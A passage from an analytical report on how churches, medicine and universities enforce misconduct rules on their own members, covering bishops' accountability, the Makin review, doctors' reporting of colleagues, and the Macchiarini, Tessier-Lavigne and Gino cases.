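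In the law's first four years the Vatican published no general account of its results. By March 2023, news reports had identified 40 bishops worldwide whom the church had investigated, or may have investigated, under the law or a similar process.

| Accusation | Sanctioned or reprimanded | Cleared | Open in March 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse or misconduct | 3 | 5 | 10 | 18 |
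| Mishandling abuse cases | 13 | 2 | 7 | 22 |

The second row shows a change from 2002, when there was no defined procedure for dealing with a bishop who mishandled a case. In the clearest American example, the pope asked Michael Hoeppner, a bishop in Minnesota, to resign in 2021 after an inquiry into whether he had pressed a man to withdraw an allegation against a priest. But 10 of the 13 bishops in that row were Polish. Two documentaries had made clerical abuse a national issue in Poland in 2019 and 2020, so enforcement may depend a good deal on local publicity.

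A list compiled from news reports also misses any action the Vatican keeps secret. In 2020 it restricted the ministry of Carlos Belo, a bishop from Timor-Leste and Nobel Peace Prize winner, over allegations that he had abused boys. The public learned about the restrictions from a Dutch magazine two years later. A secret penalty may protect the people nearest to the offender, but it does little to deter other bishops and gives victims elsewhere no reason to come forward.

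### The 2026 revision

The American bishops voted 176 to 22, with six abstentions, to revise the Dallas Charter on 11 June 2026 (La Rosa, 2026, *Bishops approve revisions to Dallas Charter*). Some bishops and victims' groups had wanted the text to deal with the abuse of adults, abuses of power, and misconduct or cover-up by bishops. Shawn McKnight, the archbishop of Kansas City, Kansas, had proposed a broader statement in 2025 that would also have protected whistleblowers. The bishops used parts of his proposal but kept the charter's narrower scope.

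McKnight then asked the conference to wait until November so that bishops could consult their review boards, priests and abuse victims. He said the document meant "morally committing ourselves, and everybody under us in our dioceses". Opponents replied that the drafters had consulted widely for several years and that more time would change little. His motion failed by 73 to 126. The 73 supporters could have blocked the charter, which needed a two-thirds majority, but most of them went on to vote for it.

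The revision responded to the priests' complaint by adding language on the "presumption of innocence". According to Hertzler-McCain (2026), in *Catholic bishops approve revised abuse guidelines despite calls for broader reform*, advocates for survivors did not object to those words but criticised the bishops for concentrating on them and neglecting other problems, including bishops' accountability and what counts as a "credible and substantiated" allegation. McKnight did win an amendment committing the bishops to train priests in the pastoral care of traumatised people.

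Barry Knestout, who chairs the bishops' committee on child protection, said that the abuse of adults was outside the charter's scope and that a separate document on conduct towards adults might follow. There is a reasonable case for treating adults separately, since abuse of an adult often involves questions of power and consent that do not arise with a child. But the New Jersey settlements over McCarrick involved adults, and 24 years after Dallas the bishops' best-known code still would not apply to the same complaints. The charter's omission of bishops matters less than it did in 2002 because the pope's law now covers them, but that law does not provide for anything like the charter's annual public audit.

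### The Church of England after Makin

The Church of England's disciplinary law of 2003 applies to all clergy, including bishops and archbishops. This makes the Church a good test of how much difference it makes when rules formally cover the people who wrote them.

John Smyth, a barrister who helped run Christian holiday camps, severely beat boys and young men in England in the late 1970s and early 1980s and later abused boys in southern Africa. Several clergy knew of the beatings by 1982, but Smyth died in 2018 without facing trial. Keith Makin, whom the Church commissioned to review the case, reported in November 2024 that the response of the Church and others "amounted to a coverup" (quoted in Christian Today, *Former Archbishop of Canterbury and other clergy facing disciplinary action*).

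Justin Welby, the archbishop of Canterbury, resigned within a week of the review's publication. It had concluded that he did too little after learning of the allegations in 2013. He accepted overall responsibility but has since disputed some of the findings. He argues that the police already had the allegations and had told the Church not to investigate further, according to Christian Today's *Former Bishop of Durham admits misconduct in handling of John Smyth allegations*. Public pressure led to his resignation, and no tribunal has ruled on his conduct.

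In February 2025 the Church's National Safeguarding Team announced disciplinary cases against ten other clergy. It added an eleventh in October. Most complaints under the 2003 law had to come within a year of the alleged misconduct, so the team needed permission from the President of Tribunals, the judge who oversees the Church's disciplinary system. He allowed seven of the first ten cases and stopped three, including the one against George Carey, archbishop of Canterbury from 1991 to 2002, according to Church Times' *Bishop Butler among seven clerics to face disciplinary action over Makin review* (2025). He also refused the eleventh, according to the Church of England's *The Makin review* (2026).

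| Position at the end of August 2026 | Clergy |
|---|---|
| No permission for a late complaint | 4 |
| No misconduct, or no case to answer | 3 |
| Misconduct proved or admitted | 2 |
| Referred to a tribunal or court, no result announced | 2 |

The first finding came in July 2026, when a tribunal decided that Andrew Cornes, a priest, had heard about the abuse from one of Smyth's victims in 1982 and had neglected his duty by not reporting it. The tribunal treated reporting as part of a priest's office even then, so the lack of a modern safeguarding code was no defence. It imposed a 12-month conditional discharge, according to the Church's notice, which Pocklington (2026) reproduces in *Rev Canon Andrew Cornes*. Penalties range from this to a lifetime ban from ministry. In August Paul Butler, a former bishop of Durham and the Church's former lead bishop for safeguarding, admitted misconduct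 at the start of his hearing. The court adjourned before deciding on a penalty.

The low number of findings, two against 11 people, may not reflect weak enforcement. A reviewer's criticism does not prove misconduct, and a fair hearing is difficult after 40 years. The safeguarding team also seems to have pursued the cases seriously. The Diocese of Gloucester's *CDM outcome* (2025) explains that when a bishop found no misconduct by one of the seven, the team asked the President of Tribunals to review the decision, and he upheld it. However, both senior figures, Carey and Butler, had retired, so the Church risked much less by pursuing them than it would have by pursuing a serving archbishop.

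Complaints against serving and retired bishops rose from four in 2024 to 11 in 2025, and four cases against bishops or archbishops went to formal investigation, compared with none the year before. Church Times' *General Synod to discuss new rules on clergy conduct next month* (2026), which gives these figures, also reports 119 allegations against priests and deacons in 2025, up from 71. The Church has thousands of priests and only about a hundred serving bishops, so an individual bishop is much more likely to face a complaint. Bishops make decisions about other people's complaints, and anyone who dislikes the result may blame them, so the higher rate need not mean that they behave worse.

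### What the new law changes for bishops

The one-year limit left a different gap in coverage, because it applied to everyone but protected the people whose failures took longest to emerge. General Synod's *Clergy Conduct Measure 2026* (2026), which is to replace the 2003 law, abolishes the limit for serious misconduct and keeps a 12-month limit, with exceptions, for lesser offences. An assessor decides which category a complaint belongs in. If assessors do not regard a failure to pass on a report of abuse as serious, many cases like those in the Makin review will again need special permission.

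The law also reduces bishops' discretion. A complaint about a bishop still goes to the archbishop, but he must send it to the assessor and, if it alleges a crime that nobody has yet referred to the police, he must refer it to them. For serious misconduct, a team in the Church's legal office investigates and the President of Tribunals decides whether the case goes to court. Complaints about an archbishop go directly to the President, who must be a senior judge or have the qualifications of a circuit judge. This clearly improves on the Catholic arrangement, in which one archbishop may both investigate a neighbouring bishop and recommend what Rome should do. The Church still chooses the investigators, although they may bring in outsiders.

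One clause could weaken all this by barring complaints about how a person carried out a function under the new law unless the President of Tribunals gives permission. Bishops carry out many of those functions, and the mishandling of complaints was central to both churches' scandals. The clause is probably meant to stop people who lose a case from starting another against the bishop who dealt with it, which is a real problem. Much will depend on how freely the President gives permission.

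Parliament forced the most important change to the text, which concerned whether disciplinary hearings should be public. The version the General Synod approved in February 2025 would normally have kept them private. Church Times' *Tribunal hearings on clergy discipline cases to go public* (2026) recounts that one member had proposed open hearings in 2024, but fewer than 25 members stood to support a debate. The drafters had argued that vulnerable witnesses might not come forward if they had to give evidence in front of the press.

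Parliament's Ecclesiastical Committee of 15 MPs and 15 peers then declared the measure "not expedient", a step no committee had taken since the early 2000s. The Church first tried to address the objection in its draft rules, but a lawyer for the committee pointed out that the rules could not override the measure. In February 2026 the Synod therefore rewrote the clause so that hearings are public unless the interests of justice or the rules require otherwise. Nobody voted against the amended measure, and three clergy abstained, according to the Church of England's *Synod approves amended Clergy Conduct Measure* (2026).

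The Synod probably changed its position on open justice in those 19 months partly because Parliament could now stop the whole reform. The arguments had hardly changed since 2024. Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, a former judge who chairs the committee, told the House of Lords that the Church had to be, and be seen to be, transparent and accountable (transcript in Church in Parliament, *House of Lords*, 2026). The measure received Royal Assent on 8 July 2026, but its main provisions were still not in force on 19 August, so the 2003 law continued to govern complaints.

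### Who employs the investigators

The Synod has been more reluctant to give up control of the people who handle abuse cases. In February 2025 it considered two plans, described in Church Times' *Synod stops short of fully independent national safeguarding* (2025). Both would have created an outside body to scrutinise the Church's work and moved the national team to a new independent employer. The more ambitious plan, Model 4, would also have transferred the safeguarding staff of every diocese and cathedral.

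Joanne Grenfell, the lead bishop for safeguarding, supported Model 4 because it would remove conflicts of interest and make standards more consistent. A priest who had survived abuse told the Synod that a "secretive, self-protecting House of Bishops" was holding back change. Many objections were practical. More than 100 diocesan safeguarding staff had written to oppose the plan. A former social worker warned that cases get lost when they pass between more organisations, and other members said that no comparable institution had ever handed over all its safeguarding.

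Philip North, the bishop of Blackburn, proposed adopting the less ambitious Model 3 for now while the Church studied the legal and practical obstacles to Model 4. His amendment passed by 23 votes to 14 among the bishops, 114 to 65 among the clergy and 106 to 86 among the laity. Grenfell called the result a missed opportunity. Self-interest may have played a part, but the vote does not show that it did, because there were also good arguments for the amendment. All three groups voted for it, though the laity were the most evenly divided, so the bishops did not overrule the others.

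A year later the Synod voted 345 to 1 for a simpler plan, drawn up by Christine Ryan, the independent chair of the board steering the reform. The plan would set up a charity, provisionally named the Independent Safeguarding Authority, to employ the national team. Most of its governing board would come from outside the Church. Its chief safeguarding officer would answer to an external regulator for decisions on cases, so the charity's board could not overrule those decisions. An ombudsman would hear final appeals about complaints. Diocesan and cathedral staff would keep their present employers and rely on the charity for guidance and training.

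On paper this gives outsiders real power over national cases, including those that involve bishops, but it leaves local cases with staff whose employer may be embarrassed by what they find. Church Times' *Synod endorses new arrangements for independent oversight of church safeguarding* (2026) reports that the Synod also rejected a deadline of July 2027 for the necessary legislation. Grenfell argued that the deadline was too inflexible and said her group hoped to bring the legislation sooner anyway. Butler-Sloss told the Lords in June 2026 that she did not expect a safeguarding measure to reach them before the end of 2027.

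## Medicine: whether colleagues report what they see

Patients usually cannot tell whether a surgeon is competent, but the anaesthetist in the operating room often can. Medical codes therefore require doctors to report dangerous colleagues. The codes apply to senior and junior doctors alike, so they avoid the gap in coverage that weakened the Dallas Charter. But they work only if a doctor is willing to accuse a colleague and somebody acts on the accusation.

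### What the codes require

The American Medical Association tells doctors to report conduct that they know or strongly suspect threatens patients. They should normally go first to the hospital body that reviews doctors' work, but straight to the state licensing board if the danger is immediate. If the conduct continues, they should go to a higher authority. The association has been gentler about illness and addiction. An earlier rule, which *AMA Code Says* (2011) reproduces, told doctors to offer help first and to report colleagues who kept practising despite reasonable offers of help.

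The UK's General Medical Council (GMC) keeps the register of doctors and can bring proceedings to remove someone from it, so its guidance carries more force than an association's code. According to the GMC's *Raising and acting on concerns about patient safety*, the duty to protect patients "overrides personal and professional loyalties", and doctors need not wait for proof. They should usually start with a manager, but should go to a regulator if the manager is part of the problem or has not done enough, or if patients face an immediate and serious risk. The guidance also lists reasons a doctor might hesitate, including fear of harming their career and fear that nothing will be done. Managers must protect staff who speak up and must not use contracts to silence them.

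### How many doctors report

Two national surveys asked American doctors whether they follow the rule to report impaired or incompetent colleagues. *Professionalism in medicine* (Campbell, Regan and Gruen, 2007) describes a survey of 3,504 doctors in six specialties, of whom 1,662 replied, a weighted response rate of 58%. Of those who replied, 96% agreed that they should report such colleagues. Yet 45% of those who knew of such a colleague had failed to report at least once, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Study Finds Doctors' Attitudes Not Always in Sync with Behaviors*.

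In 2009 an overlapping team surveyed doctors again, with new questions and with psychiatrists added. *Physicians’ Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences*, by DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, reports replies from 1,891 of 2,938 eligible doctors (64.4%). Of those who replied, 64% completely agreed that doctors should report every significantly impaired or incompetent colleague. In the previous three years, 17% had known of such a colleague in their own hospital, group or practice, and 67% of those 309 doctors said they had reported the most recent case.

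The surveys differ too much to show that doctors' attitudes got worse while their behaviour got better. The 64% excludes doctors who only "somewhat" agreed, and the researchers had reworded questions that almost everybody endorsed the first time. The questions about behaviour also differed, since a doctor who once kept quiet may still have reported the latest case.

DesRoches and colleagues also asked the 309 doctors whether they had stayed silent for particular reasons in those three years. The most common reason was a belief that someone else was dealing with the problem (19%), followed by a belief that nothing would happen as a result of a report (15%) and fear of retribution (12%). These percentages are low partly because most of the 309 had reported their most recent case, and only about 100 had kept quiet. If those 100 include all 36 doctors who feared retribution, fear played a part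 for about a third of the doctors who kept quiet.

The most common reason for not reporting, that somebody else would act, could be harmless if several doctors knew about the colleague and decided independently. If three doctors each have a two-thirds chance of reporting him, the chance that nobody does is only about 4%. But doctors who each expect somebody else to act aren't deciding independently, and some dangerous doctors have only one witness. Reporting was lowest in practices with one or two doctors, where there are probably the fewest witnesses. In those practices, 44% of doctors who knew of a case reported it, compared with 76% in hospitals.

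Graduates of foreign medical schools were also much less likely to report than graduates of American ones (45% versus 73%). The researchers suggest that outsiders, and doctors who rely on colleagues for referrals, may have more to fear from retaliation. The survey did not test this explanation.

All these figures come from doctors' own accounts, which probably overstate how often they report. But nobody checked whether the colleagues were incompetent, and some cases may have been disagreements about treatment. Matthew Wynia of the American Medical Association's ethics institute nonetheless took the second survey as proof that "individual physicians cannot always be relied on" to report, according to Scientific American's *Many physicians fail to report incompetent or incapacitated colleagues*.

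No later national survey of American doctors seems to have used the same questions, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed. MDDUS's *Don't turn a blind eye* describes a 2011 study of nearly 3,000 doctors in which about 40% did not accept a duty to report every case, but the American respondents came from the 2009 survey. Recent British evidence measures doctors' reluctance to speak up rather than whether they report. The GMC (2025) found that more than one in five trainee doctors hesitated to escalate concerns about patient care. Senior doctors at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge said they feared for their careers or expected no action if they spoke up (Wilkinson, 2026, *Senior doctors fear speaking up at hospital under patient safety investigation*).

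### Bristol

Stephen Bolsin became a consultant anaesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in September 1988. He soon noticed that children's heart operations took longer there than at the Brompton Hospital in London, and that the children spent longer on the bypass machine. In autumn 1989 he told the professor of anaesthesia, who advised him to keep a record. The following summer he told the head of the anaesthesia division. The BRI Inquiry's *Final Report*, from the public inquiry into children's heart surgery at the hospital, records that the head of the division later said Bolsin had no data at the time.

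The hospital did have data. The heart unit's own annual reports gave death rates for children under one, alongside the most recent national figure.

| Year | Bristol | UK |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 26.5% | 21.8% |
| 1988 | 37.9% | 22% |
| 1989/90 | 37.5% | 18.8% |

These reports circulated inside the hospital, but nobody had a duty to respond to them. James Wisheart, one of the two surgeons, attributed the difference to a small number of complex operations. Because figures for a single year were too small to prove much, the unit's doctors pooled several years, and by 1989 the pooled results were consistently worse than the national average.

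Outsiders had heard warnings too. In 1986 a professor in Cardiff wrote that people regarded the Bristol service as "at the bottom of the UK league for quality". The official in charge of specialist services told the inquiry that the letter included no evidence and that he was cautious about it because Wales wanted its own heart centre. That was a fair reason to check the claim, but he also said that monitoring performance was not his group's job.

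Bolsin wrote to the hospital's chief executive in August 1990. He and another anaesthetist, Andrew Black, later compiled death rates for the unit's operations. Bolsin showed these to senior colleagues and, in 1994, gave them to an official at the Department of Health. The hospital called in outside experts only in 1995, after a boy died in an operation Bolsin had opposed. Bolsin took a job in Australia the following year and has said speaking up ended his career in Britain. Others who raised concerns were threatened or ignored, according to The Irish Times' *Up to 35 babies at hospital died `unnecessarily'*.

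In 2001 the Bristol Royal Infirmary (BRI) Inquiry estimated that 30 to 35 more children under one had died after open-heart surgery at Bristol from 1991 to 1995 than would have died in a typical English unit. The estimate is statistical, so it cannot identify which children would have survived elsewhere. The inquiry's *Final Report Summary* rejects the explanation that Bristol simply had sicker patients. It describes a "club culture" in which a few people had too much control and the chairman and board either belonged to the club or counted as outsiders. National bodies each assumed that another was checking the quality of care.

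The inquiry did not think the staff were bad people, and it accepted that parts of its judgement relied on hindsight. But its account makes the survey results look more worrying, because by 1989 Bolsin would already have counted as a doctor who had reported a colleague, about six years before anyone outside the hospital reviewed the surgery.

### Chester

A similar failure occurred long after the Bristol inquiry, even though the law and the GMC's guidance by then protected whistleblowers. In 2015 and 2016, doctors at the Countess of Chester Hospital raised concerns that someone might be deliberately harming newborn babies. A jury later convicted a nurse, Lucy Letby, of murdering seven of them. Lady Justice Thirlwall's public inquiry reported in September 2026 that managers and outside bodies had repeatedly failed to act or call the police, according to the Department of Health and Social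 Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026).

The inquiry did not consider whether Letby's convictions were sound, which is a question for the Criminal Cases Review Commission. Its criticism of the hospital holds either way, because the duty to protect patients begins when someone is suspected of harming them. Thirlwall found that nobody seemed to understand this (Pilling, Barlow and Payne, 2026, *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds*).

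Doctors who spoke up at Chester also faced threats of referral to the GMC, according to *GMC referral ‘must never be used as a weapon’, says regulator* (Lowden, 2026). A referral can endanger a doctor's career even if the regulator eventually dismisses it. The system that obliges doctors to report can therefore give a hostile manager a way to punish them for reporting.

### What hospitals report

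American hospitals have their own duty to report to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database opened in 1990 to stop doctors from escaping a bad record by moving. A hospital must file a report if concerns about a doctor's competence or conduct lead it to restrict or remove the doctor's right to treat patients there for more than 30 days. It must also report a doctor who gives up that right during an investigation or in exchange for avoiding one.

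Hospitals can avoid these triggers fairly easily by suspending a doctor for exactly 30 days, arranging supervision that does not formally restrict what he does, or letting him resign before an investigation begins. This solves the hospital's problem and lowers the risk of a lawsuit, but the doctor's next employer learns nothing about it.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found in 2009 that nearly half of American hospitals had never filed such a report. Hospitals had filed about 650 a year in total, although the government had expected 5,000. Over 17 years, that is about two reports for each of the roughly 5,800 hospitals. If every hospital had been equally likely to file, about 15% would have filed none by chance.

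However, a rural hospital with a dozen doctors may have had nothing to report, and some hospitals deal with problems early enough that they never need a long suspension. Public Citizen's count is also old. It shows that reports were much rarer than the law's designers expected, but not how many hospitals evaded the rule.

### What makes reporting more likely

A legal duty to report gives a reluctant doctor an excuse to speak, since she can tell colleagues she had no choice. Its effect is hard to measure. Many American states already required reports in 2009, when a third of surveyed doctors who knew of a case had not reported the most recent one. Australia also has mandatory reporting, and *Health Impairment Notifications About Doctors to the Australian Medical Regulator, 2012–2022* counted 1,732 reports of impaired doctors over ten years, excluding New South Wales. Only 31% were mandatory.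 The regulator took no further action in about 61% of the cases with a recorded outcome, which may mean that many reports were weak or that the doctor was already getting treatment. Without figures from before the law, these figures cannot show whether it increased reporting.

Legal protection covers only part of what many doctors fear. Most American states give immunity to doctors who report, according to Mansky (2010), but immunity from a lawsuit does not replace lost referrals or repair relations with a head of department. In Britain, a 1998 law protects whistleblowers from dismissal and victimisation, but it did not prevent the threats at Chester. Protection probably works best when someone outside the hospital can enforce it before the doctor's career suffers.

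Treatment programmes may encourage reporting by making a report less damaging to the colleague. In the 2009 survey, 9% of the doctors who knew of a case had stayed silent because they expected excessive punishment. *What do you do if your relief comes to work intoxicated* (Gay, Steratore and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that 84% of emergency physicians referred to such programmes completed them and were practising five years later. Doctors who know this may be more willing to report a colleague who drinks. Treatment programmes are less relevant to surgeons like those at Bristol, whose problem was not addiction.

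Anonymous channels reduce the personal risk of reporting, and an anonymous complaint started the investigation of the University of Michigan's president. They offer less protection in an operating theatre, where only a few people could have seen what happened. They can also shield a malicious accuser. In *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting*, a survey of about 120 American doctors, 62% said that hospitals applied their review process inconsistently, and one wrote that the "chair targets enemies". Doctors with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, so the survey is weak evidence of how common such abuse is. A channel that is confidential but not anonymous lets investigators question the accuser, but she has to trust them with her name.

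Routine outcome data can reveal a problem even if no colleague speaks. After Bristol, the government required heart units to report death rates for individual surgeons, and in 2004 the surgeons' professional society published results for every consultant who performed adult heart surgery, according to *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons’ Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery*. In the concealment model, such data raise the chance of exposure without anyone having to risk a career.

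The profession still had to decide what counted as a bad result. According to *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients*, an early report left out each surgeon's death rate and showed only whether the surgeon met a standard, defined as falling within the 99.99% confidence interval around the national average. Suppose the national death rate is 2%. A surgeon who performs 200 operations would expect four deaths, but could have 11 and still meet the standard. A margin this wide protects surgeons who have bad luck, but it also misses some poor surgeons. The Guardian obtained the surgeons' figures through freedom of information requests and published them.

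Publishing death rates may also lead surgeons to turn away the sickest patients, and adjusting the rates for risk only partly solves this. The rates are most useful for common operations with a clear outcome. They will not reveal a psychiatrist who misdiagnoses patients, or a doctor who arrives drunk but has not yet harmed anyone, so patients still depend on colleagues to report such doctors.

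## Universities: whether an institution can investigate its own researchers

A reader who notices a suspicious image in a scientific paper can report it, but can rarely find out whether somebody faked it. Finding out requires the laboratory's notebooks and computer files, and interviews with the people who worked there. The author's university can usually get all of these, so in the United States and many other countries it investigates its own researchers. If it finds misconduct, it may lose grants, a famous professor and some of its reputation.

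An essay in The Conversation argues that universities teach ethics to every profession except their own. It reports that the writer's university library had 1,321 books under "medical ethics" and five under "academic ethics". A library catalogue is weak evidence about conduct, and research misconduct is a partial exception to the argument. American universities have detailed procedures for handling it because the federal government requires them as a condition of research funding.

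### A case under the federal rule

The main federal rule applies to research that the US Public Health Service supports, including work funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The government revised the rule in 2024, and universities must follow the new version for allegations they receive on or after 1 January 2026. Suppose a junior researcher tells her university that a professor used one image to represent two different experiments in an NIH-funded paper.

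The university's research integrity officer first assesses the allegation. The current rule, *Responsibilities of Institutions* in the eCFR, requires an inquiry if the alleged conduct would count as research misconduct, the rule covers the research, and the allegation is credible and specific enough to lead to evidence. The university must then promptly secure the professor's data, if possible before he learns of the complaint. The Department of Health and Human Services had proposed a 30-day limit for the initial assessment but dropped it after commenters called it unrealistic, according to the preamble to its *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024).

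The inquiry is a preliminary review of whether the allegation deserves a full investigation. It should take no more than 90 days, although the university can take longer if it records why. The university's interests can probably influence the result most easily at this stage. If the university decides to investigate, it must send its inquiry report to the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), the federal agency that oversees these cases. If it decides not to, it keeps its records in case ORI asks for them, and it does not have to tell the junior researcher its decision.

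The department also dropped its proposal that universities wait until the investigation to decide whether a researcher had made an honest error. Slides on the final rule from COGR (2024), an association of research universities, list the change under institutional discretion. A good argument for the change is that a full investigation of an obvious slip is hard on an innocent scientist. But a university can now accept an innocent explanation at the inquiry stage, though it must complete an investigation before finding anyone guilty.

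An investigation must begin within 30 days and finish within 180 unless ORI grants an extension. Investigators examine the relevant records and interview the professor, the junior researcher and other witnesses. The professor receives transcripts of the interviews and has 30 days to comment on a draft report. The transcripts help him defend himself, but Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* warns that sharing them may deter junior scientists from testifying against senior ones.

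The investigators recommend a finding, and a senior university official makes the final decision. Some commenters wanted the research integrity officer to be allowed to make that decision too. The department refused because it thought two people would reach a fairer result than one. However, both normally work for the university. The rule requires universities to deal with any personal, professional or financial conflict of interest between the people running the case and the people involved in it. It has no equivalent requirement for the university itself, which may depend on the professor's grants. The only passage on an institution's own conflict of interest allows small institutions to ask ORI for guidance.

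ORI then reviews the university's record. According to the eCFR's *Responsibilities of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, ORI can send the record back for more work, make its own finding of misconduct, or direct the department to take over the proceedings. The department can also try to recover the grant money. A university that breaks the rule substantially or repeatedly can lose its "assurance", the registration it needs to receive Public Health Service research funds.

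Federal money therefore gives universities reasons both to hide a breach and to admit it. In the concealment model, having to repay a grant raises the cost of admitting a breach (A), while the possible loss of all such funding raises the cost of a cover-up (D). Losing all funding seems a remote threat, since ORI handled 18 compliance reviews in 2025 and has more than 6,000 assurances on file. A whistleblower lawsuit may worry a university more. In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle a former employee's lawsuit alleging that it had used false data to win and keep federal grants.

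### How often universities find misconduct

Universities do find against their own researchers. The Office of Research Integrity's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the results of 127 cases that ORI closed in 2025 after a university completed an investigation.

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| University found misconduct, and ORI made no separate finding | 82 |
| University found no misconduct, and ORI agreed | 43 |
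| ORI made its own finding of misconduct | 2 |

Universities had therefore found misconduct in roughly two-thirds of these investigations. This is good evidence that they don't routinely clear their staff, but it covers only cases that got past the assessment and the inquiry. ORI received 446 allegations in 2025, and nobody outside the universities can say how many credible complaints ended before an investigation.

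The public hears about very few of the findings of misconduct. ORI can publish its own findings, of which there were two, but the other 82 stay confidential unless the university or somebody else reveals them. The department had proposed letting ORI publish notices about such cases. Many commenters objected that this would be an overreach and breach confidentiality, and the department left the decision to the universities.

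When ORI decides not to pursue a case, the university's finding still stands, and ORI may only have thought the university's penalty was enough. One official told Retraction Watch that the number of cases the agency reports also depends on how many allegations it receives and how complex they are (Kate Travis, *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025*). Even so, a university that hires a scientist from one of the 82 cases may never learn about the case, much as a hospital may not learn why a doctor left his last job.

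### Three prominent cases

The best-known cases involve people whom their universities had strong reasons to protect.

| | Karolinska Institute | Stanford | Harvard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accused | Paolo Macchiarini, surgeon | Marc Tessier-Lavigne, university president | Francesca Gino, business professor |
| Who raised it | Four doctors at the university hospital | Online commenters, then a student newspaper | Three researchers who run a blog |
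| Who judged | The vice-chancellor, after an outside expert's report | Five outside scientists, for the trustees | Three business school professors, then the university |
| Time to first result | 14 months | 8 months from the first article | 20 months |
| What changed the result | A television documentary and a change of leadership | Press coverage, which prompted the inquiry | Nothing so far, but a lawsuit is pending |

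### Karolinska and the outside expert

The Karolinska Institute, a medical university in Stockholm whose professors award the Nobel Prize in medicine, hired Macchiarini in 2010. *Karolinska Institutet and the Macchiarini case* (Heckscher, Carlberg and Gahmberg, 2016), the report of an inquiry the university's board later commissioned, concluded that the vice-chancellor had taken part in the recruitment in a way that made it look already settled. The university had received very negative references, including a warning about falsehoods in Macchiarini's CV, but did not pass them to its recruitment committee.

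In 2011 and 2012 Macchiarini implanted synthetic windpipes in three patients at the university hospital. The university described these operations as research successes when it evaluated its use of funding. Two of the patients had died by early 2014, and the third died in 2017.

Four doctors at the hospital complained in 2014 that Macchiarini's papers described his results too favourably. The university asked Bengt Gerdin, a retired professor from Uppsala, to examine seven papers, and in May 2015 he concluded that Macchiarini had committed misconduct. In August the vice-chancellor, Anders Hamsten, decided that Macchiarini had been careless in places but had not committed misconduct.

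Hamsten departed from Gerdin's opinion after Macchiarini and his co-authors sent in more than 1,000 pages of comments and documents, and he said that Gerdin had lacked significant data on two of the patients (Karolinska Institutet, 2015). New evidence can justify overruling an expert, but Hamsten never asked Gerdin for his view of the new material, and Heckscher and colleagues found that the university had apparently not given Gerdin everything he had requested. They called the decision "poorly justified". The university could also have consulted a national expert group, but had not done so in any of the six complaints against Macchiarini.

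That November the university gave Macchiarini another one-year post. In December Gerdin, on his own initiative, reviewed the new material and told Hamsten that he stood by his conclusion. The university did not act on this until after Swedish television broadcast a documentary about the patients in January 2016. Hamsten resigned in February, his acting successor reopened the case within days, and the university dismissed Macchiarini in March, as Karolinska Institutet's *The Macchiarini case* records. In 2023 an appeal court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for aggravated assault on the three patients.

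The university did not reverse its decision on the six papers about the patients until June 2018, four years after the first complaints. Karolinska Institutet's *Seven researchers responsible for scientific misconduct in Macchiarini case* (2018) describes fabricated and distorted accounts of the patients' conditions. By then the university had a new president, who had no part in the 2015 decision and could blame it on his predecessors. This fits the concealment model, which predicts that new leaders find disclosure easier.

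In 2015 the university found that one of the four doctors who had complained had been careless over a grant application, after a complaint that he had used data from Macchiarini's group without permission. Karolinska Institutet (2017) overturned that decision after Hamsten had left. In 2018 it found one of the four responsible for misconduct as a co-author of a paper they had reported. The president argued that reporting a paper cannot free its authors from responsibility for it. The principle is fair, but co-authors often know most about a fraud, and they will be slower to report it if they expect the same verdict as the person they accuse.

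### Stanford and its president

Users of PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on published papers, had questioned images in Tessier-Lavigne's work for several years before Stanford acted. In November 2022 The Stanford Daily, the student newspaper, reported that a journal was reviewing one of his papers. The trustees opened an inquiry within days.

An ordinary investigation would have been awkward because the officials who normally run one answer ultimately to the president. The trustees don't answer to him, but one of them left the committee overseeing the inquiry after the newspaper reported that his firm held $18 million of stock in a company Tessier-Lavigne had co-founded. The committee hired a former federal judge to run the inquiry, and he recruited five prominent scientists from outside Stanford.

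In July 2023 the scientists reported on 12 papers. They found no evidence that Tessier-Lavigne had falsified data himself or had known about falsification when the papers came out. But they concluded that other people in his laboratories appeared to have manipulated data, and that he had repeatedly failed to correct mistakes decisively. He resigned as president, stayed on as a professor, and agreed to retract three papers and correct two more.

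Publicity prompted Stanford's inquiry into research by its then president, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, but did not determine the findings. The scientists who investigated rejected the most serious allegation in the student newspaper, The Stanford Daily, that his former employer, the biotechnology company Genentech, had discovered fraud in a 2009 paper on Alzheimer's disease. They may have been right, although the newspaper reported that some people with knowledge of the matter would not speak to them without a guarantee of anonymity. Stanford published the full report, so outsiders could at least compare the two accounts.

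### Harvard and the objections to its process

In July 2021 the researchers who run Data Colada, a blog that checks published research for signs of fraud, told Harvard Business School that they believed Francesca Gino, a prominent professor there whose subjects included honesty, had manipulated data in several studies. A committee of three business school professors, with help from an outside forensic firm, concluded in March 2023 that she had committed misconduct. Harvard put her on unpaid leave that June and revoked her tenure in May 2025, the first time it had done so to any professor in about eighty years. Gino denies fabricating data.

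Harvard clearly enforced its rule against a star researcher, but the bloggers could publish their evidence whatever it decided. Exposure was therefore almost certain, and the university had little to gain from hiding the result.

The dispute is now mostly about procedure. Ethier's *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard ‘Tries To Completely Sidestep’ The Central Question* (2026) describes a court filing in which Gino's lawyers say the school waited months before telling her about the case and handled it under an interim policy written for the purpose. They also say that confidentiality rules kept her from questioning witnesses freely, a limit of two advisers stopped her from hiring her own data expert, and the committee made her prove her innocence. In a statement quoted in Poets & Quants' *Francesca Gino Wins A Round In Her Continuing Courtroom Drama* (2025), Gino said Harvard had forbidden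 her to discuss the case during both the investigation and the tenure proceedings.

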